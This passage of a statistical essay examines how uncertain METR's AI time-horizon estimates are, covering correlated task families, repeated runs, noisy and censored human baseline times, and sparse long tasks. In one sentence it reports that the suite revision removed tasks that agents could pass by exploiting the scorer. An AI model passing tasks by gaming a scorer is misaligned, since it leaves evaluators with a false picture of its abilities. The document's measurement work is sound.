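According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, an average of 2.9 per family. If the correlation within families, ρ, is 0.5, the design effect is 1.94 and the 228 tasks give about as much information as 117 independent ones. Near a 50% success rate, the confidence interval is then ±9 points, compared with ±6.5 if all 228 tasks were independent.

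The effective number is lower if families differ in size, because the largest ones contribute many related results. Suppose 60 of the 79 families had one task each and the other 19 shared the remaining 168 about equally. With the same ρ, the suite would be equivalent to about 59 independent tasks in a simple average. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reduces this problem by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine counts three times as much as a family of one instead of nine times. In the invented example, this would raise the effective number from 59 to about 88.

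The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and published tests give very different values. Miller reports that adjusting for related questions in results from Anthropic's models made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. These ratios imply the approximate correlations below.

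The other two values come from Qiu's *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026). GSM-Symbolic uses a template to create many versions of the same school mathematics question. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues from 12 code repositories.

| Test | What related tasks share | Approximate ρ | Worth of 100 tasks in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | Question template | 0.74 | 13 |
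| DROP | Passage | 0.54 | 17 |
| MGSM | Problem, in different languages | 0.28 | 28 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 0.09 | 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Code repository | 0.04 | 75 |

Adding variants of existing tasks is therefore a poor way to enlarge a suite, but different issues from one repository can be nearly as good as unrelated tasks. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and found that the standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. Problems from the same template are so highly correlated that doubling the number per template from five to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random.

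For a human baseline, the relevant ρ is that of the gap between the agent and people. If a family is equally hard for both, its difficulty cancels out. But an agent may be unusually strong on a whole family because its training included many similar problems, and more tasks from that family would repeat the same advantage.

Evaluators handle families inconsistently. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests whether agents cause unwanted side effects, has 201 tasks but treats its 47 templates as the independent units. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests setting up software environments, has 136 tasks in 14 families. It accounts for the families when comparing models, but its intervals for each model's success rate treat all 136 tasks as independent. If ρ were 0.5, the 136 tasks would give as much information as about 25 independent ones, and the interval for a success rate near 50% would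 be ±19 points instead of ±8.

### Repeated AI runs

Repeated runs on the same task behave like a task family with a high correlation. With r runs per task, each task counts as r/(1 + (r − 1)ρ) tasks with one run each, where ρ is now the correlation between runs on the same task. That number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many runs there are.

If GPT-5 passed half its runs on the tasks where its results were mixed, as the previous section assumed, ρ would be 2/3 for METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. METR normally makes six runs per task, so 20 tasks like these would produce 120 runs. Those runs would give about the same precision as 28 tasks with one run each, and unlimited runs on the 20 tasks would give only the precision of 30. Treating the 120 runs as independent would give a half-width of ±9 points instead of the correct value of about ±19.

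Repeated runs help more when results on the same task are less consistent. In an example from Miller, the model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes ρ equal to 1/3. Four runs per question then halve the variance compared with one run, and unlimited runs reduce it by two thirds. Repeated runs probably help less on METR's tasks, since in 83% of the sets of runs that Nguyen and Fithian examined, the runs all succeeded or all failed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, also considers it plausible that runs launched together share a software fault, which would make their results more correlated.

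*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports on five attempts at each of 15 tasks. Intervals based on tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated every attempt as independent. This implies that the 75 attempts gave about as much information as 33 independent ones.

Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem either. A model with its randomness setting at zero may give the same answer every time, but Miller shows that this can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which further runs can't reduce. If a model's success rates on true-or-false questions were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, removing the randomness would triple the variance between questions.

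### Bootstrapping a handful of tasks or families

A bootstrap that resamples whole families accounts for related tasks, but its intervals are too narrow when there are few families.

The same happens with few independent tasks. In the first section's seven-task example, the t-interval for new tasks runs from −10 to +30 points, while a bootstrap gives roughly −5 to +25, about a quarter narrower. Part of the difference is because resampling measures variation around the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the data as the true average is. The rest is because the bootstrap doesn't widen the interval for small samples, as the t-interval does with its larger multiplier.

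If the analyst resamples only whole families and there are two of them, every resampled average lies between the two families' averages. The interval can't extend beyond that range, even though a third family's average could easily fall outside it. With one family, every resample is the same and the interval has no width.

Qiu measured how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the score on the full set of tasks. For 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from ten templates, intervals that accounted for the templates contained it 85% of the time, which is too low but much better than the 51% for intervals that ignored them. For 40 SWE-bench tasks, the intervals contained the full score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and never when they came from one.

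The missing information has to come from other data, so Qiu estimated ρ from separate results and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. For SWE-bench, results from three earlier AI systems were nearly as useful as results from ten.

Human baselines could use earlier studies in the same way, although ρ varies between models and Qiu did not test it for human–AI gaps. An evaluator would need earlier results from both people and agents on several tasks per family. Without those results, limiting the claim to the families in the study is safer than relying on a bootstrap over two or three families.

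## Estimating how long a task takes people: spread, time limits and failed attempts

Completion times are harder to measure than pass rates. Calculating a time horizon requires a human completion time for every task, and evaluators usually have to estimate it from a few people, some of whom give up or run out of time. The estimate can change several-fold depending on who attempts the task and how the evaluator treats failed attempts.

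### How much programmers differ

The well-known claim that some professional programmers work 28 times as fast as others comes from a 1966 experiment in which Grant and Sackman had 12 experienced programmers write and debug programs. On one program, the slowest person spent 170 hours debugging and the fastest spent 6.

Prechelt (1999) explains two mistakes behind the 28:1 ratio in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*. Half the programmers worked at a terminal, and the other half submitted their programs and waited two hours for each result. Among people working under the same conditions, the largest ratio was 14:1. Three of the 12 had used assembly language instead of the recommended high-level language, and leaving them out reduces the ratio to 9.5:1.

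The ratio of the slowest person's time to the fastest's is a poor measure of spread because it grows with the size of the group. Suppose times are lognormal and the typical person in the slower half takes twice as long as the typical person in the faster half. The slowest of 12 people will usually take about 5 times as long as the fastest, and the slowest of 100 about 13 times as long.

Prechelt therefore compared the median time of the slower half with that of the faster half, using 1,491 measurements from 614 people on 61 tasks. The ratio was typically about 2 to 1, and higher for writing programs. It did not rise with task length. For most kinds of task, the times had a long right tail, with a few people taking far longer than the rest. These ratios may be too low for professional work, because most participants were students and many experiments included people who saved time by handing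 in worse work.

### The error in a task's measured time

METR's baseliners differed more than this. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR treats the time of each successful attempt as the task's true time multiplied by lognormal noise. The standard deviation of this noise, σ, estimated from tasks with several successful attempts, is 0.78 in natural logarithms. A typical attempt in the slower half therefore takes 2.9 times as long as a typical attempt in the faster half.

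When METR has no successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes after consulting an expert. METR compared estimates made in advance with successful attempts on tasks that had both, and from this put σ for an estimate at 1.05.

With n successful attempts, the standard error of the average log time is σ/√n. The geometric mean therefore has a 95% chance of being within a factor of exp(1.96σ/√n) of the true time.

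| Evidence for the human time | 95% factor | Interval around a measured 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's estimate | 7.8 | 15 minutes to 16 hours |
| 1 successful attempt | 4.6 | 26 minutes to 9 hours |
| 3 successful attempts | 2.4 | 50 minutes to 5 hours |
| 5 successful attempts | 2.0 | 1 to 4 hours |
| 10 successful attempts | 1.6 | 1¼ to 3¼ hours |

Precision improves slowly with more attempts. Estimating a task's time to within a factor of 1.5 takes 15 successful attempts, and METR's original study averaged fewer than four per HCAST task, counting only tasks with at least one. Times for most of the longest tasks are even less certain because METR has only estimates for them. If a researcher estimates 16 hours for one of these tasks, the true time could be anywhere from 2 to 125 hours.

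METR discards the estimate of a task's length once someone completes the task, which loses some information. If the errors in the estimate and the completion time are independent, one successful attempt provides as much information as 1.8 estimates. Averaging the logarithms of the two times, with a weight of 1.8 for the attempt and 1 for the estimate, gives a 95% factor of 3.4, compared with 4.6 for the attempt alone.

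A standard deviation does not capture every problem with a time estimate. No baseliner completed a task that abstractapplic contributed to HCAST. METR's main evidence for the task's length was the hours reported by a tester whom abstractapplic had recruited, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

### Time limits

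METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task. If someone is still working at the limit, the result is a *censored attempt*, one that ended without success and so gives only a lower bound on the completion time.

Suppose a task has a true median time of eight hours, σ is 0.78, and everyone works until they succeed or reach an eight-hour limit. Only the faster half will finish. The lower half of a bell curve averages 0.80 standard deviations below the middle, so the geometric mean of the successful times is 8 × exp(−0.80 × 0.78), or about 4.3 hours. An evaluator who averages only the successes will record slightly over half the true median time.

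The error is small for tasks well below the limit and severe for tasks above it.

| True median time | People who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of their times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |
| 32 hours | 4% | 5.9 hours |

The longest task in the table takes 16 times as long as the shortest but appears to take only three times as long. Recruiting more people doesn't correct this, because the average converges on the wrong value. The time limit also makes the spread between people look smaller. On the eight-hour task, the successful times have a standard deviation of 0.47 in log units instead of 0.78. METR estimated the 0.78 from successful attempts, so the real spread is probably somewhat larger.

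abstractapplic gives an example in which two tasks end up with the same measured time. One takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with every time equally likely, and the other takes from 1 to 100. In both cases, the people who finish within eight hours have times spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours. The pass rates are very different, though, at 78% and 7%. The failures therefore contain the information that the successful times have lost.

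### Using the failed attempts

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends before every patient has died or recovered. They use *survival analysis*, which treats a censored observation as a lower bound on the time instead of discarding it. For a human baseline, the event is completing the task, and the survival time is how long the person takes to complete it.

Suppose six engineers attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three finish, after 2, 3 and 5 hours. One gives up after 4 hours, and two are still working when the limit is reached. The geometric mean of the three completion times is 3.1 hours.

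The *Kaplan–Meier method* estimates the share of people who would still be working at each moment. When the first engineer finishes at 2 hours, five of the six remain, so the share falls to 83%. At 3 hours, four of those five remain, and the share falls to 0.83 × 4/5, or 67%. The engineer who gives up at 4 hours leaves the calculation without lowering the share, so three people remain. When one of them finishes at 5 hours, the last completion, the share falls to 0.67 × 2/3, or 44%. The estimated median time is 5 hours because that is when the share first drops below half.

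This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it can't estimate a median beyond the time limit. If the share never falls to half, the evaluator learns only that the median is over eight hours. This is common with long tasks.

An *accelerated failure-time model* can go further because it assumes a shape, such as the lognormal. ("Failure" comes from studies of machines breaking down. Here it means finishing the task.) For a task with median time m, the model finds the value of m that makes all the results most probable together:

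**Likelihood = ∏ f(tᵢ) × ∏ S(cⱼ)**

Here f(tᵢ) is the probability density of finishing at tᵢ, the time of success i, and S(cⱼ) is the probability of needing longer than cⱼ, the time at which failed attempt j ended. With a lognormal distribution and σ fixed at 0.78, the best estimate for the six engineers is 6.1 hours, about twice the figure from the successes alone. The 95% factor falls from 2.4 to 2.0, so the three failures narrow the interval about as much as two extra successes would.

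The correction can be much larger. If one person finishes in 6 hours and four others run out of time at 8, averaging the successes gives 6 hours, while the model gives about 16. The 16-hour estimate assumes the lognormal shape holds well beyond the observed times, so it is only a rough guide. With so few attempts per task, it is also better to estimate σ by fitting all the tasks together.

Both methods assume that a person who stops at a given moment had the same chance of finishing later as the people who carried on. A fixed time limit satisfies this assumption because it stops everyone regardless of progress. Giving up often violates it, because a person who quits after four hours is probably stuck and would have needed longer than a colleague who kept going. The methods then still underestimate the time, though by less than ignoring the failures would.

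For the six engineers, this assumption makes a modest difference. If we assume that the engineer who quit could not have finished within eight hours, the model's estimate rises from 6.1 to 6.6 hours. If we instead drop that engineer from the data, it falls from 6.1 to 5.6. The range would be much wider if many people quit early. Some of them might never have finished because they lacked the necessary knowledge, but a lognormal model assumes that everyone finishes eventually.

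A wrong submission is also hard to classify. If an engineer submits a faulty solution after three hours, a correct one would have taken them longer. But an engineer who guesses after ten minutes to move on to another task provides almost no information about the task's length.

### METR's reasons for counting only successes

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out failed attempts. First, measuring how success depends on time for each task would be expensive because it would take many more attempts. Second, people often fail for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and others stopped for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or interruptions. METR's pay scheme also rewarded successful completions, so someone who was struggling could expect to earn more by guessing, or by giving up and starting another task.

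The second reason is a good argument against counting every failure as evidence of a long task. A web developer's failure at a cryptography task is little evidence of how long it takes a cryptographer. But the argument doesn't apply to competent people who were making progress when the time ran out. Leaving them out produces the error described above. Kwa and colleagues accept that it makes their times too short, particularly for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. They expect the short times to make AI models look less capable than they are.

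An evaluator can separate the two cases only by recording why each attempt ended. METR recorded its baseliners, so someone could in principle sort many of the old failures by why they ended. Pay can also affect the times of people who succeed. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR paid baseliners by the hour, which rewards slowness, although they also earned bonuses for speed.

### The human success curve

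An evaluator who counts failed human attempts can calculate a time horizon for people in the same way as for an AI agent. Kwa and colleagues expected a human time horizon of about eight hours, because that was how long their baseliners could work, but they got about 1.5 hours. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low.

Time limits probably account for part of the gap. In the earlier example, people who never give up have a 50% chance of finishing a task with a true median of eight hours. But METR's method would rate that task at 4.3 hours, so that would be the human horizon on METR's scale, instead of eight hours. Early quitting, poor matching of people to tasks and other problems would then have to account for only the difference between 4.3 and 1.5 hours.

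*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that evaluators should use the curve of human success rates by task length, despite its flaws. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so a model could outperform them at every length and still have a modest 50% time horizon. METR's fitted curve puts its baseliners' success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%. Requiring an AI model to pass half of such tasks to count as human-level would hold it to a standard that the people in the study did not meet.

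The essay proposes defining the horizon differently, as the task length up to which the model succeeds more often than the baseliners. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 for the baseliners, and it succeeded more often than they did on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. By the proposed measure, AI horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

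METR's objection about incentives matters more for human success rates than for human times. A baseliner who gives up early has no effect on a time based only on successes, but lowers the human success rate and makes the AI model look better by comparison. The essay concedes that the baselines are weak and calls for better ones, but argues that even weak baselines are more informative than a 50% threshold with no known connection to human performance.

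The proposed horizon is also very sensitive to small changes in the human curve. METR's curves are straight lines when the logarithm of the odds of success is plotted against the logarithm of task length. If a is a line's height at one minute and b is the amount by which it falls each time the length doubles, the AI and human lines cross at length t, where

**log₂ t = (a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human)**

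When the slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and t becomes very large. The human slope was 0.38 and the slope for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.40, which put the crossing point at 444 billion minutes. Reducing the human slope by 0.02 would lower the crossing point to about a year. In the essay's stronger hypothetical baseline, people pass half of the 16-hour tasks, and the crossing point falls to 36 minutes.

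The essay warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally. A sounder comparison would use success rates, each with an interval, within the range of task lengths METR tested. Opus 4.5 did better than METR's baseliners throughout that range. This is a meaningful result about those baseliners, but they may have done much worse than people with a good reason to keep going.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

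A task time based on a single attempt has a 95% factor of 4.6, but a time horizon depends on many such times, and their errors partly cancel out if they are independent across tasks. Suppose 25 tasks have lengths close to an agent's horizon, with one successful attempt each. The average error in their log times has a standard deviation of 0.78/√25, or 0.16, which corresponds to a 95% factor of 1.36. With 100 such tasks, the factor falls to 1.17.

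Adding tasks doesn't reduce an error that all the human times share. If every baseliner is unusually fast, or the computer environment slows everyone down, all the times are wrong in the same direction. An agent's horizon is measured on the same scale, so it shifts by the same factor. If every human time should be twice as long, correcting them doubles the agent's horizon without changing its results.

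In a reanalysis published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler measured how both kinds of error affect METR's horizons and carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Including the uncertainty in human times | Intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| A shared error as large as the differences between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
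| Any of the variations tested | Doubling times move by less than 10% |

The intervals widen by only 14% because the choice of tasks already makes them wide. If the errors from task choice and human times are independent, their variances add, and human times account for about 23% of the total variance. Most of the other 77% would remain even if METR knew every human time exactly.

Counting failures has a larger effect and raises every horizon, as Kwa and colleagues expected. But the reanalysis counts failures regardless of the reason for quitting, so their objection still applies. If many of the failures came from baseliners who were bored or badly matched to their tasks, the true correction would be smaller.

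The factor of 2.3 is a stress test that shows what would happen if the baseliners as a group were as unusual as one person who is a standard deviation faster or slower than average. By Witkin's count, 140 engineers made the HCAST attempts, and random sampling is very unlikely to produce a group of that size that is so unusual. It would take a systematic cause, such as recruiting mainly from an unusual group or giving everyone unfamiliar tools.

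Doubling times are more robust because a shared error multiplies every AI model's horizon by the same factor. If all the horizons are too short by half, the doubling time is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues similarly note that a sample of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so they are more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. In their example, OpenAI's o1 model had a horizon of 39 minutes, and at the growth rate they had measured, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving all the horizons would delay this by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

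An error that grows with task length affects the trend. One possible cause, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks. If baseliners are typical on one-minute tasks but twice as fast as typical people on 16-hour tasks, a measured rise in the horizon from one minute to 16 hours would really be a rise from one minute to 32 hours. That is 10.9 doublings in the same period instead of 9.9, so the true doubling time would be 9% shorter than the measured one.

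Time limits cause the same kind of error, since they shorten the measured times of long tasks most. The measured times of short tasks, by contrast, can be too long. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. For tasks lasting only seconds, METR built a separate web application because its usual set-up could add tens of seconds to the measured time.

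Annotators for SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each issue would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Kwa and colleagues gave their baseliners four issues that annotators had estimated would take under 15 minutes. The baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean of 33 minutes was more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that the analysis had assigned to such issues. On two issues rated at one to four hours, the baseliners' times agreed well with the estimates.

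Six tasks are too few to measure this error precisely, but it could distort a trend. Times that are too short for easy issues reduce the horizons of weaker models and leave those of stronger models largely unchanged. An early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the time estimates may explain the faster growth.

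On METR's original suite, abstractapplic found that removing all the tasks with estimated times barely changed the trend. One suggested reason was that AI models at the time failed most of those tasks, so their exact lengths didn't matter. This finding is less reassuring now, because newer models complete many more of the long tasks whose times are mostly estimates.

### Correcting a horizon for noisy human times

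Even independent errors don't cancel out completely, because noise in the human times also flattens the curve from which METR reads a horizon. Some tasks rated at eight hours really take two, so an agent will pass more of them than their rating suggests. Some rated at one hour really take five, so the agent will fail more of those. Success therefore appears to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, which usually lowers the 80% horizon.

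The longest time estimates in a suite also tend to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Suppose the true times in a suite centre on one hour, and about two thirds of them are within a factor of 4.5 of that. If researchers estimate with METR's typical error that a task takes 20 hours, the best guess for its true time is about 7.5 hours. An agent that passes many of these overestimated tasks will seem to have a longer 50% horizon than it does.

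METR can't remove the noise from its data, but it can add more and observe what happens. This is the idea behind *SIMEX*, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR multiplied the human times by random factors based on its estimates of σ, leaving out the tasks that take seconds. The amount of added noise is λ, so that λ = 1 adds as much variance as the data already contain. METR made 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ, calculated the horizon in each, and fitted the curve

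**horizon with added noise / original horizon = exp(kλ)**

The original data are at λ = 0. Data with no noise would be at λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the original multiplied by exp(−k).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. It had little effect on the 50% horizons of models released before Opus 4.5, which were further from the end of the task suite. The effect also depends on the shape of the curve METR fits. When METR gave every model's curve the same slope, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by only 6%.

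The extrapolation is uncertain because nobody can observe the results at λ = −1. At λ = 1, 95% of the simulated horizons for Opus 4.6 were 0% to 150% above the original value. Overall, METR judges that noise may inflate the leading models' 50% horizons enough to justify reducing them by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

METR also tried a simpler check that needs no extrapolation. It capped every human time at eight hours, assuming that several tasks really do take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours. Large overestimates for a few very long tasks are therefore unlikely to explain most of those horizons, although the cap would not correct a two-hour task rated at six hours.

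Counting failed attempts raises horizons, while correcting for noise lowers them. METR estimates that the noise correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40% under its usual curve. If ErnestScribbler's 28–47% increase from counting failures also applied to that model, and the two corrections simply multiplied, the final horizon would be between 23% lower and 10% higher than METR's original figure. They may not simply multiply, because an analysis that included censored attempts would probably find a larger σ, which would increase the noise correction. METR lists human failures among the factors its model does not yet include, and suggests a Bayesian model to account for noisy task times directly.

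## Task length and the uncertainty of time horizons

The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty to a time horizon than errors in human times do, because only tasks near the length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time help much in estimating that length. As agents improve, that length moves towards the long end of METR's suite, which has the fewest tasks.

### From results to a horizon

METR fits a *logistic curve*, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 100%, to each agent's results. If p is the agent's probability of success on a task with human time t, the curve is

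**log(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)**

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The slope b is the amount by which it falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so

**80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39/b)**

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6. The curve predicts that it will pass 77% of 30-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. With the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.4, the 80% horizon would be only 11 minutes, so an error in the slope affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

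To fit the curve, METR searches for the values of h and b that maximise

**Σ w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))**

where the sum runs over tasks, S is the share of the agent's runs that passed the task, and w is one over the square root of the size of the task's family. Each agent gets its own h and b.

METR calculates the confidence interval by bootstrapping over task families, tasks and runs, recalculating the weights and fitting a new curve in each round. Any given family is absent from about 37% of rounds, so a horizon that depends heavily on a few families will vary a lot between rounds.

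METR redraws the tasks and refits the curve separately for each agent, so the resulting intervals are a poor guide to whether two agents differ. For example, GPT-5's interval on the current suite, 117 to 480 minutes, overlaps most of Claude Opus 4.5's. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, a better comparison would fit both curves to the same redrawn tasks in each round and calculate an interval for the ratio of the two horizons.

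### Why tasks near the crossing matter most

An agent with a slope of 0.6 and a 2-hour horizon will pass 98.4% of one-minute tasks, and with a 4-hour horizon it would pass 99.1%. Telling these two rates apart would take thousands of one-minute tasks. On two-hour tasks, the pass rates would be 50% and 65%, a difference that is much easier to detect.

Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*. When the slope b is known, one result on a task with success probability p provides b²p(1 − p) units of information about log₂ h. This amount is largest at p = 0.5. Information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error of log₂ h is one over the square root of the total.

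| Task length, as a share of the horizon | Predicted success | Information, compared with a task at the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 65% | 92% |
| 1/4 | 77% | 71% |
| 1/16 | 92% | 31% |
| 1/64 | 97% | 10% |
| 1/256 | 99% | 3% |

Tasks longer than the horizon follow the same pattern, so a task twice as long as the horizon is as informative as a task half the horizon's length. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, an 11-minute task provides a tenth as much information as a 12-hour task. Short tasks are cheap, but they can't replace long ones when the agent has a long horizon.

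With n tasks at the horizon and one result on each, the total information is nb²/4. The estimate then has a 95% chance of being within a factor of 2^(3.92/(b√n)) of the true horizon.

| Tasks at the horizon | 95% factor, slope 0.6 | 95% factor, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 31 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

METR's results imply a slope of about 0.6 if all agents share the same slope, and about 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. A flatter curve makes the crossing harder to locate because success rates differ less between task lengths. Repeated runs help a little. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 2/3, six runs on each of 14 tasks would reduce the factor of 3.4 to 2.8. The factor would rise again if the tasks were related.

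*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, December 2025) objects to drawing conclusions about AI timelines or US-China competition from only 14 tasks. The calculation supports this objection for single models. With 14 tasks, one model's horizon would need to be several times another's before anyone could confidently rank the two, although comparing them task by task would help.

The table assumes that the analyst knows the slope. If tasks lie on both sides of the crossing, estimating the slope adds almost no error, because a change in slope barely moves the crossing. It adds much more when the crossing is at the end of the suite. Suppose a suite has 15 independent tasks per doubling of length, slightly more than METR's average, and the slope is 0.6. An agent whose horizon is in the middle of the suite has a 95% factor of 1.6. If its horizon equals the length of the longest task, half the informative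 tasks are missing, which raises the factor to 1.9. Uncertainty about the slope then raises it to 2.7.

### METR's task suites

METR's original suite of 170 tasks had 14 that take people eight hours or more, which was too few by the end of 2025. METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It stressed that readers should take the interval seriously, because a different random selection of the harder tasks could have given a very different horizon.

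The January 2026 revision brought the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which left 102 unchanged. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that agents could pass by exploiting the scorer. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper confidence limit on Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

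These figures are similar to the 3.4 and 2.3 in the table for 14 and 31 tasks with a slope of 0.6. The match is partly luck, because many tasks shorter than eight hours also reduce the uncertainty in a horizon of about five hours, while related tasks and an unknown slope increase it.

The number of long tasks with measured human times fell from six to five in the same revision, so METR's extra precision at the long end came entirely from tasks whose lengths it had only estimated.

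Within weeks, a new model was nearly too capable for the larger suite to measure. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit is more than twice the length of any task.

A rough calculation shows why METR couldn't rule out such a high value. With a slope of 0.4, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should pass about 46% of 16-hour tasks, and an agent with a 66-hour horizon about 69%. With 31 independent tasks of around that length, the 95% interval for a pass rate is about ±18 points, so the results can barely distinguish the two horizons. Tasks of 100 hours would distinguish them better. The predicted pass rates there are 23% and 44%, so the results would also constrain the part of the curve where the pass rate is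 below 50%.

A few tasks can also change the estimate itself. Alexander Barry of METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks. Opus 4.5 had not fully solved four of them. Its success rates on those four were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

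Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The model seems to be unusually good at optimisation problems in general. Both 12 hours and 7 hours are therefore reasonable estimates of its time horizon. They differ because optimisation makes up a different share of the long tasks behind each estimate.

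In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current task suite. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of what METR could measure. Nearly all the suite's tasks are shorter than that, so the upper limit of the confidence interval depends mostly on how the analyst extends the curve.

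### The November 2026 update

METR needed harder tasks and introduced them in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The lengths of the new tasks are a weak point. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says METR estimates that they would take people far longer than the tasks in the original suite. A 27-hour task would occupy an engineer for more than three working days, so measuring several successful attempts at each one would be very expensive. If researchers' estimates for the long tasks were all 50% too high, a measured horizon of 27 hours would actually be 18 hours.

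The 27-hour figure also covers only tasks with checkable answers. The update includes more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on some of them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

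Combining this result with the older ones gives a misleading growth rate. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and the best public models had a horizon of 27 hours in November. Those figures suggest a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's figure of 3.6 months. Part of the gap may come from the huge uncertainty in the 12-hour estimate. The new tasks may also be harder for AI than older tasks of the same rated length, which would lower every model's horizon. A growth rate is only meaningful if all the models attempted comparable tasks.

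### The shape of the curve

METR's bootstrap fits a logistic curve in every round, so its intervals don't reflect the possibility that the true relationship has another shape. For example, a logistic curve steep enough to fit the long tasks predicts almost certain success on the short ones, but agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial.

A few such failures can change the whole fitted curve. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the agent fails, the fit's log-likelihood drops by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a result predicted at even odds. A flatter curve can avoid the large penalty because it predicts more failures on easy tasks. Flattening lowers the 80% horizon. For the strongest models, it also raises the 50% horizon, because the suite has no very long tasks to keep the predicted success rate low at those lengths.

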